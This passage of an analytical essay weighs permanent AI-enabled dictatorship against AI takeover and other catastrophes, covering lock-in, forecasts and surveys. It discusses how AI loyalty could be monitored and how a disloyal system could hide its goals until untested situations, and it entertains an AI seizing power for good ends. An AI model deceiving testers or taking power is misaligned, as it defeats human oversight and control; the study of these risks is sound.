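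Ageing seems to have little effect on how long the average dictator rules. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University used data on political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they never aged. He told 80,000 Hours that the average would rise by only about four years, from about twelve, because most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them. The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about particular cases. According to 80,000 Hours (2018), he puts the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, which could reflect better medicine or better methods of keeping power.

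Sandberg's average may also be a poor guide to what would happen if several dangers disappeared together. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2% chance of dying. The expected length of rule is about eight years. Removing the risk of death alone would raise it only to ten years, while removing the risk from rivals alone would raise it to fifty. If both risks were removed, nothing in the example would end the dictator's rule. No past dictator has been free of both, so historical data provide little evidence about how long such a dictator would last.

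Caplan considers the possibility of permanent totalitarian rule in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he observes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and that Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or have merely been unlucky. He thinks they last only if each generation of leaders passes power to true believers. But to keep up with freer countries, the regimes must expose future leaders to outside influences that weaken their faith. He therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about moves towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to keep up with.

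Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000, according to Econlib (2008). He admitted that this was guesswork. His estimate also predates modern AI, and it uses a threshold of 1,000 years, while the example above requires 100,000 years to count as persistent.

### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They don't claim that this is likely, and for most of the argument they assume that the institution already has more military and economic power than everyone else combined.

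The institution would first store its founder's goals so that they didn't change as power passed from one person to the next. Writing preserves goals poorly because a dead writer can't say how those goals apply to something new, such as a technology that didn't exist when the Bible was written. An AI system could study the founder's opinions in great detail and apply them to new cases long after the founder's death. Engineers might eventually be able to copy a whole human mind.

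Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly by storing several copies, comparing them and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. These figures assume the errors are independent, so the copies would have to be far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

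Stored goals have no effect unless someone carries them out, and human soldiers and officials can defect. The institution would replace them with AI systems that shared its goals. Nobody knows how to guarantee that superintelligence would share them, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI about as capable as people would be enough. A ruler without serious rivals could ban more capable AI, which weakens Aguirre's argument that nobody could stay in control. However, a ruler who needed superintelligence to seize power would have to control it before any such ban could help. If the ruler failed to control it, misaligned AI would probably run the lasting regime.

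A loyal system's values might still change as it learned about the world, as people's do. To detect this, the institution could run an untouched copy of the original AI and ask it to judge its successors. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. For an important decision, the institution could run many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could also reset its working systems regularly. If some argument kept making the systems doubt the founder's goals, the institution could ban the argument or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

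These checks have weaknesses. An original copy would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a world thousands of years later, and that learning might change its values. A disloyal system could also wait for a situation its testers could not simulate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision in unfamiliar situations and tools for reading a system's internal workings. Those tools would have to be much better than today's to give a ruler confidence for thousands of years.

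The remaining dangers to the institution are revolts, disasters and inventions that shift the balance of power. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard watching each of eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of world output. The institution might not need to watch people so closely, and could let them do and say almost anything except build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or escape into space.

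Natural disasters would be less dangerous to machines than to people. Dust from an asteroid or volcano could block the sun and kill crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power. New inventions would rarely help rebels against an institution with vastly more AI workers. The main uncertainty in this part of the paper is about cyber attacks, since a flaw shared by every part of a centralised system could bring down the whole system.

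Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid, and those about keeping AI loyal as less certain. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Their reasoning shows that the known causes of collapse might be removable, but it cannot rule out unknown ones, and even a very small risk matters over such long periods. An institution with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being destroyed by something nobody had thought of would last about 10,000 years on average.

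### Immortal rulers and rule extended in steps

MacAskill's August 2025 essay for Forethought adds ways for power to last without a carefully designed constitution. One is immortality, through medicine or a digital copy of the ruler's mind. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might be less stable than it sounds, because people's goals are partly selfish, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, and each copy might want to be the one in charge.

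A mortal ruler could instead design successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences. A dictator could then govern a population that sincerely approved of the regime, with no need for secret police. The same technology could make values permanent without a dictator, if each generation designed the next to share its morals. People might also alter their own minds, as a religious zealot could do to keep their faith regardless of the evidence.

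None of this has to be ready on the day of the coup. The dictator in the first section used ten secure years to gain twenty more, and MacAskill continues the series to forty and beyond. He calls the point at which it can go on indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity". Whether a ruler reaches that point depends on how quickly the risks fall. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the ruler has a 90% chance of surviving each one. Getting past 100,000 years takes 14 periods, and the chance of surviving them all is

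0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23%

The chance keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. But if the risk of losing power halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of ruling for ever is about 81%. The ruler would have to make each period safer than the shorter one before it, which no past dynasty has managed for long.

Even leaders with no grand ambitions might take the first steps toward permanent rule. If AI caused decades' worth of technological and political upheaval in a few years, they would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Surveillance that helped them prevent terrorism would also help them stay in office. Once it was in place, making their rule last much longer might take little more effort.

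MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, a fall of a third would shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. The estimate is weak evidence about how likely a permanent tyranny is, because it is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it and because a wise constitution or a fair division of space could also reduce the variance.

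### Whether the effects would wash out

Empires and religions that once seemed eternal have vanished, and an AI dictatorship might vanish too. This history seems to support the objection that the effects of present actions fade over time. MacAskill replies that past instability need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but then settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing partly because people die, fail to control their successors and encounter new inventions, and all three could end.

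Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state it cannot easily leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% within a thousand years. This supports the view that some state of society will become permanent, but gives little reason to think it will be the regime of whoever seizes power first. An AI dictatorship could last 500 years and collapse long before a quite different society became permanent. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that the first regime would be permanent than against lock-in in general.

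The effects of extinction might also partly fade over time, though people who make the objection usually treat extinction as an exception. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. If those civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less in the long run than it first appears.

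The objection also weakens the long-run case for preventing AI takeover, because that case depends on a judgement about the civilisation that AI systems would build. It would be inconsistent to dismiss permanent dictatorship on these grounds while still treating AI takeover as a lasting catastrophe.

### Rival powers

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky admits that lock-in is one of the least developed parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to be able to remove ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as sources of instability. He is much less sure about competition between societies, because a ruler with complete control of one country could still face attack from another.

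Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias criticised Karnofsky on this point. It describes a future in which populations grow until everyone has to work almost constantly to survive. Karnofsky replies that such a world might still be predictable in important ways, because the most productive and aggressive beings would spread furthest. Competition could therefore prevent a permanent dictatorship and still lead to a lasting outcome that nobody chose.

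Competition might also end if one country turned a short lead in AI into dominance over the rest, or if several powers agreed to leave one another alone. MacAskill suggests that such powers could train their armies' AI systems to enforce a treaty and then inspect each other's systems, though this would require far better inspection methods than exist now.

Rivals could also coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways around them. A similar advantage might last if it still held once nothing important was left to invent. The distances between stars could make space settlements especially hard to conquer. MacAskill estimates that the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. Whoever had the most power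 when that became possible could claim most of the territory and perhaps keep it for ever.

Until then, rivalry between countries seems to be the best reason to doubt that a national dictatorship would become permanent. A ruler who had seized one country would lack the worldwide dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes. Machines would solve part of Caplan's dilemma, because robot officials would not lose faith when they saw richer neighbours. But a ruler with serious rivals could not safely halt philosophy and technology, the surest way to keep values fixed, because the country would be helpless against rivals that kept advancing.

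### Rulers who change their minds

A ruler who could stay in power for ever might not want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. If a dictator kept the ability to change those goals, the future would depend on one person's decisions. If an immortal dictator had a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to free everyone, they would probably do so within about 700 years, even if nobody else could ever force the decision.

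A ruler who never heard any criticism might be much less likely to give up power. MacAskill argues that people improve their moral views partly because others challenge them, and a dictator could avoid all challenges. Fear of what follows a loss of power is another reason to keep it. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of leaders in dictatorships built around one person faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% in those run by a dominant party. Loyal robots might make retirement safer, but a ruler would have to trust them to keep protecting someone who no longer commanded them. A ruler might also alter their own mind so they could never reconsider.

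Permanence therefore requires several things to go the ruler's way. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone who seizes power can control the AI, a 40% chance that rivals then fail to remove them, a 50% chance that they never choose to give up power, and a 70% chance that nothing else destroys the regime. If each figure assumes success at the earlier stages, the chance of permanence is

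0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7%

In the first section's invented comparison, a seizure of power had a greater expected loss than a biological attack if its chance of being permanent was above 5%. Halving any one of these four figures would reduce that chance to 3.5% and reverse the ranking. Nobody can currently estimate any of the four to within a factor of two.

### AI and autocratic control today

AI already makes some kinds of repression cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost of mass surveillance and the labour it requires. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, although this figure does not show whether the technology works.

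The most careful evidence that facial-recognition AI helps police suppress unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of police purchases of the technology. Police bought more of it in the three months after unrest, which makes its effects hard to measure because a simple comparison would find the most AI in the most restless places. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that makes protests more likely produced less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

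An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a typical difference between places, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to about half. Buying AI together with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made little difference. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of AI rather than from better local government. Police forces that bought AI later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

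Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. An autocracy could therefore strengthen itself by buying surveillance and improve the technology at the same time. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. The imports coincided with wider declines in the quality of these countries' institutions, though the AI may not have caused the declines.

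All this proves very little about whether AI could make a seizure of power permanent. The Chinese study measured local unrest over a few years, under a government in no danger of falling, and it explicitly denies that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright found that autocracies using digital repression faced a lower risk of protests, according to Democracy Digest. But insiders are a greater threat to most dictators than protests are, and *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) points out that research on digital repression has mostly ignored them. Facial recognition also still needs police officers to make the arrests. We would learn much more from evidence that AI was replacing those officers, or the generals and ministers who might plot a coup.

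AI could even make autocracies less stable. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it will in the longer term, because a government can threaten a dissident with prison but not an AI agent that breaks the law. This danger to the regime would shrink if rulers learned to control AI reliably. Automation could also leave a regime with many unemployed and angry citizens, though they might endanger it only as long as a crowd could still overwhelm the police.

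## How likely each outcome is

Published estimates of how likely someone is to seize power through AI, and of how likely the other threats are, range from a fraction of a percent to 50%. The forecasters were often predicting different events over different periods, and some worry far more about AI in general than others do.

### Published estimates

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something." Without AI, he would have said around 2%. He gave no number for the next five years but wouldn't rule out a coup in that time. He said AI research might be automated within three years, a few people might control superintelligence a year later, and the coup might follow a year after that.

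Christiano's estimates for AI takeover are much higher. Wells reports that Christiano found it hard to say what he meant by a "high risk" within three years, but called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real chance is lower because governments may slow development. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel that, if nothing slows progress, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That forecast concerns AI's capabilities. If both one-year figures assume the same conditions, they imply a takeover in about three in ten of the cases where AI becomes that powerful.

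*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, both if nobody took new precautions and if governments and companies took practical, affordable ones.

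Another panel gave far lower figures. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The same post gives Amodei's estimate, a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

The institute's July 2025 paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered biology separately. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

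Older estimates are mainly of historical interest. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave no separate figure for permanent dictatorship. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) repeats the 1 in 10 figure as the chance of human extinction, but Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes disasters that people survive.

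| Event | Chance | Period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seizure of power by people** | | | |
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | "10% or something" | 30 years | Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution, 2025 |
| Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | 18%; 11% with precautions | To late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 |
| **Loss of control** | | | |
| AI takeover | "High risk"; "something like a coin flip" at top speed | 3 years | Christiano, in Wells, November 2026 |
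| AI takeover | About 10% | Next year | Christiano, in Constantin, November 2026 |
| Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI | About 17%; 9% with precautions | To late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 100 years | Ord, 2020 |
| **Biological and cyber attacks** | | | |
| Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyber attacks | 21%; 12% with precautions | To late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 |
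| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Each year | Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025 |
| Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 100 years | Ord, 2020 |
| **Any cause involving AI** | | | |
| AI-related catastrophe | 0.3%; 2% | By 2030; by 2050 | Expert panel, in Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026 |
| Human extinction | 25% | Next few decades | Amodei, in Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026 |

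### Different events, different periods

Davidson's 10% is for a coup in one country, which is much less than ruling the world. It also isn't obvious what would count as such a coup. Davidson told AXRP that a military coup is sudden, but an "executive coup", in which a leader already in office removes one check after another, is much fuzzier. Two people could agree on everything a president had done and still disagree about whether it was a coup.

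The Delphi figures need even more care. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. A loss of $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a cyber attack could cause it without killing anyone.

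Saeri and colleagues' category of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18% is not the chance of a dictatorship. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments used a much stricter test, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

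The risks also overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some disasters twice. "Dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5%, covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned AI, so it includes much of what the experts judged under other headings.

Some widely reported figures don't make clear what event they describe. One example is CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026. "Could" might mean that AI will be able to kill everyone or that it will actually do so. Christiano's two one-year figures show how far apart the probabilities of the two can be.

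### Putting two estimates on the same footing

Davidson's and Christiano's figures would be easier to compare if both covered the next three years and both described domination of the whole world. If the risk of a US coup were the same every year, a 10% chance over 30 years would mean about a 1% chance over three:

1 − 0.9^(3/30) ≈ 1%

Davidson expects the risk to be concentrated in a dangerous period when AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials. If the new systems then protect the balance of power, coups could become much less likely than they are today. If all of the 8 percentage points that AI adds to his estimate belong to that period, and there is a 50% chance that the whole period falls within the next three years, AI contributes 4 percentage points to the risk over those three years. Ordinary politics adds about 0.2.

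A US dictator would still have to dominate the rest of the world. If one in five succeeded (an invented figure), the chance of world domination through a US coup within three years would be about 0.2% with a steady coup risk, or 0.8% with a concentrated one. Christiano's 50% figure is roughly 60 to 240 times higher.

The gap between Christiano's estimate for AI takeover and Davidson's for human takeover mostly reflects their different views of AI, rather than a difference between the two threats. Davidson thinks AI takeover and AI-enabled coups are about equally likely. Christiano's figure also assumes development at full speed. Estimates of several threats by the same people are a better guide to how those threats compare.

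### Surveys that cover several threats

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest such survey in 2023, with more than 2,700 AI researchers, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations", and the same share did so for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

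Respondents were less concerned about misaligned AI, which was not among the top five scenarios. Those ranged from false information, which worried 86% of respondents, to worsening inequality, which worried 71%.

The question asked about concern, which may reflect how likely an outcome is or how terrible it would be, so the apparent tie between dictators and terrorists may not mean that the two threats are equally likely. The question also covers much more than new seizures of power, because rulers who already hold power could use AI to control their populations.

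AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% among 1,321 researchers who considered any cause involving future AI, but 10% among 661 others who considered only humans' inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. A third group of 655 answered a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

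Estimates of existential risk from AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites research in which different wordings changed college graduates' estimates by a factor of nearly a million. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. Wording might sway AI researchers less, but they have no special skill at forecasting. Only 15% of those invited to the paper's 2023 survey took part, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

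The Delphi study is more recent than AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which again covered more than 1,000 researchers, and it compares the threats more directly. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts, whatever their speciality, to choose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, a difference of fewer than ten people. Misaligned AI was again outside the top five, though some experts who worried about it may have chosen "dangerous capabilities" instead, an option that 21.6% of all the experts chose.

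The Delphi probabilities were also close together. The plausible range for weapons and cyber attacks (15% to 28%) mostly overlaps the one for power centralisation (12% to 25%). However, only experts in a given risk estimated its probability, and they may be unusually worried about it. Neither survey suggests that experts consider the misuse of power much less likely than terrorism, and the two surveys give little support for ranking one above the other on likelihood alone.

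Researchers may be growing more uneasy about AI in general. In 2023, about 35% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so this is only a rough sign of a trend.

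### What past forecasts reveal

We can't check an estimate of how likely permanent dictatorship is against past cases, but we can compare forecasts of AI progress with what happened. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the previous 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

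Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

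Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, and that predictions for several other tests were close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

Todd's findings are a good reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner than most forecasters did. They are a poor guide to which disaster would follow, because rapid progress could help terrorists, would-be dictators and misaligned AI systems alike. New evidence changes the relative chances of two outcomes as follows:

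new ratio of chances = old ratio × (chance of seeing the evidence before outcome A ÷ chance of seeing it before outcome B)

If rapid progress is about equally likely to come before a coup and before an AI takeover, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and the ranking barely changes.

Other parts of the forecasting record might change the ranking slightly. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. If AI's abilities keep growing faster than organisations adopt it, cyber attacks would become dangerous sooner than coups that rely on robot armies. But adoption was also somewhat faster than expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%.

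The link between an unexpected advance in AI and a particular risk is clearer in biology. Most experts in the July 2025 study had expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. By the experts' reasoning, the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. The laboratory trial that found little benefit to novices is a reason to doubt that the risk rose that much.

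AI may soon produce better estimates than people do. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, for which several leading models make weekly forecasts of AI catastrophes, biological risks and cyber risks. The models also estimate how each risk would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to less familiar ones. A takeover is among the least familiar subjects, and a misaligned model would have a reason to give a reassuring answer about it.

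### Warning signs

Some events would justify large changes to these estimates. Suppose someone accepts Davidson's 10% and then sees the US army buy thousands of robots that obey only the president. If such a purchase were four times as likely in a country heading for a coup as in one that wasn't, the chance of a coup would rise to about 31%.

Davidson suggests watching how much of the army and government is run by AI, and whether those systems would refuse illegal orders. He would also watch the gap between the leading AI company and its rivals, the share of the economy that a few companies control, and whether courts and legislators can find out who is using AI to design weapons. Signs of democratic decline, such as censorship and attacks on the press, matter too. The gap between companies is a weaker indicator of the risk that a head of state seizes power, because a head of state could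 have loyal robots without having the best AI.

The most worrying evidence of AI takeover risk would be a model that pursued the same forbidden goal across many unrelated tasks and hid what it was doing. Cheating on a single test is much weaker evidence. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings would be a strong reason to lower the estimate. Christiano said in Toronto that recent events were roughly what he would expect shortly before something very bad happened. He thinks a government slowdown would lower the risk, though he would still consider it "exceptionally high".

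The clearest sign of a growing biological threat would be if the laboratory trial were repeated with current models and novices who used them succeeded far more often than those who didn't. It would be worse still if models that anyone can download gave novices the same ability. Experts in the July 2025 study thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%.

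Criminals and states already use AI in cyber attacks, so another attack would be little evidence that the danger had become catastrophic. Better evidence would be attacks that shut down several power or water companies at once, damage that took weeks to repair, or a lasting rise in the number of serious flaws that attackers exploit before anyone can fix them.

Automating AI research would raise the chance of both a coup and an AI takeover, and it might leave little time to respond. Davidson expects the danger of an AI-enabled coup to appear and be settled, one way or the other, within about four years. There might therefore be no presidential election between the first clear warning and the outcome.

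## Which outcome would be the greatest loss

Knowing how likely an outcome is and how long it would last does not tell us how bad it would be. Suppose that one of three things was certain to happen and to last: humanity died out, AI systems with their own goals took charge, or a few people ruled everyone else. Anthropic has not ranked the last two. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, which lists among the most catastrophic outcomes a global takeover by AI or by a group of people, including Anthropic's own staff. People who do rank the two disagree about what would follow each one and about what makes a future good.

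### What would follow extinction

Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and nothing that happened later could make up for that. Its long-run cost is less certain because, as MacAskill's essay for Forethought points out, another species or an alien civilisation might take humanity's place. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, roughly in line with his estimates, and the chances are independent, the chance that nobody replaces humanity is

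0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Extinction would then destroy only a quarter of the future's expected value, if the replacements were as good as humanity on average. This matches the 75% reduction in MacAskill's illustration.

The chance of a replacement also depends on the cause of extinction. A virus that killed only people would leave other mammals, which could evolve to replace humans. Mirror bacteria that destroyed all life on Earth would leave only the aliens, so the chance would fall to 50%.

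The quality of the replacements matters just as much. If they were half as good as humanity, preventing extinction from the virus would be worth 37.5% less instead of 75% less. If they were more than a third better, extinction would make the very long-term future better. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that other civilisations would not be much better than ours.

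*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* uses models of how often spacefaring civilisations arise and how they spread. The 84% is a best guess, and a more conservative estimate is 64%. Both depend on an unusual view of decisions, which counts the effects of choices made by exact copies of us as well as our own. A very large universe may contain such copies, who choose whatever we choose. There would be more of them if civilisations were common, so the calculation gives extra weight to universes with many civilisations. The claim is mostly false for someone who counts only what their own choice causes.

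*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* multiplies the 84% by 90%, a guess at how valuable other civilisations would be relative to ours, to get about 75%. This matches MacAskill's figure, but the match is weak confirmation because both figures rely on guesses about beings nobody has observed.

### Why AI might be a better ruler

Anyone who calls AI takeover bad for the very long run is judging that a civilisation built by AI would be worse than a human one. MacAskill expects most readers to make that judgement, but he sees no strong reason to make it and yet refuse to judge between, for example, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. One objection is that any two human futures would be more like each other than like a future run by AI. MacAskill replies that human futures probably still differ dramatically in value.

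In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and people still learn that some selfish behaviour benefits them. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than a parent can watch a child, and can reward it for kindness much more often. Davidson therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, and he thought the models of January 2025 already did.

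### Who would seize power

A randomly chosen person or AI system is unlikely to take over the world, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would seize power. Both are probably worse than average. Davidson illustrates this with two curves of values, one for people and one for AI. The curve for people is narrow because most people want familiar things such as love, friendship and games. The curve for AI centres on better values but is much wider, because nobody knows what future systems will care about.

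Suppose moral quality is scored from 0 to 100, and any person or AI system scoring below 50 would seize power if they could. People's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 70, averaging 55, and AI systems' scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100, averaging 60. The people who would seize power score between 40 and 50, averaging 45, while the AI systems that would do so score between 20 and 50, averaging 35. In this example, an AI takeover is worse than a human one, even though AI systems score higher on average.

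The result could easily go the other way. If people's scores were spread evenly from 10 to 100, they would still average 55, but those who would seize power would average only 30. Davidson thinks people vary massively, and that someone who took over the world would probably be self-obsessed and manipulative.

He also thinks a fixed cut-off is too simple. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI system might take over to end poverty, for example. Its developers would clearly have failed to make it accept correction, but might have succeeded in giving it decent goals. If seizing power had nothing to do with moral quality, the AI systems that seized it would average 60, like the others.

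Davidson's argument started a long debate on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Some commenters accepted the argument if giving AI good values is easy, but not if it is hard. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty affects how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it is, the reply was that it affects both.

This is a serious problem for his conclusion, because most AI takeovers would happen in the hard world. If the two worlds are equally likely, and AI takes over in 5% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, then nine in ten AI takeovers happen where AI's values are likely to be worst. Human takeovers would be more common in the easy world, since a ruler needs AI that obeys. Another commenter offered some reassurance, arguing that alignment research makes a difference mainly in close cases, and that an AI system whose training had only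 just failed would probably keep some human values.

### What AI might want

Other commenters doubted that today's models are good at all. They argued that a capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so its behaviour is little evidence of what those goals are. One compared Claude to an alien that has learned our language and knows people will kill it unless it is nice. A defender replied that someone who plays the same role in every relevant situation has become that role. But no AI system has ever had secure control of the world, so the way these systems behave now may be a poor guide to how they would behave if they had it.

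Davidson called the models of early 2025 humble, cooperative and kind. That description fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests. Davidson had warned that developers would rely more on training with automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward steady progress and careful use of resources rather than kindness. He thought AI with those drives might use much of the future for things that people would find worthless, but would still create a lot of value.

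He also doubted that AI would want anything truly alien, because he thinks people and machines divide the world into similar concepts. A commenter objected that trained systems often learn the wrong goal. For example, software meant to identify tumours has learned to identify the rulers beside them in photographs. Someone else replied that a ruler is still a human concept, so the example shows only that AI may want something other than what its developers intended. The first commenter called this a reasonable criticism, but expected more complex systems to have accidental goals that are harder for people to understand.

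### What a human dictator might do

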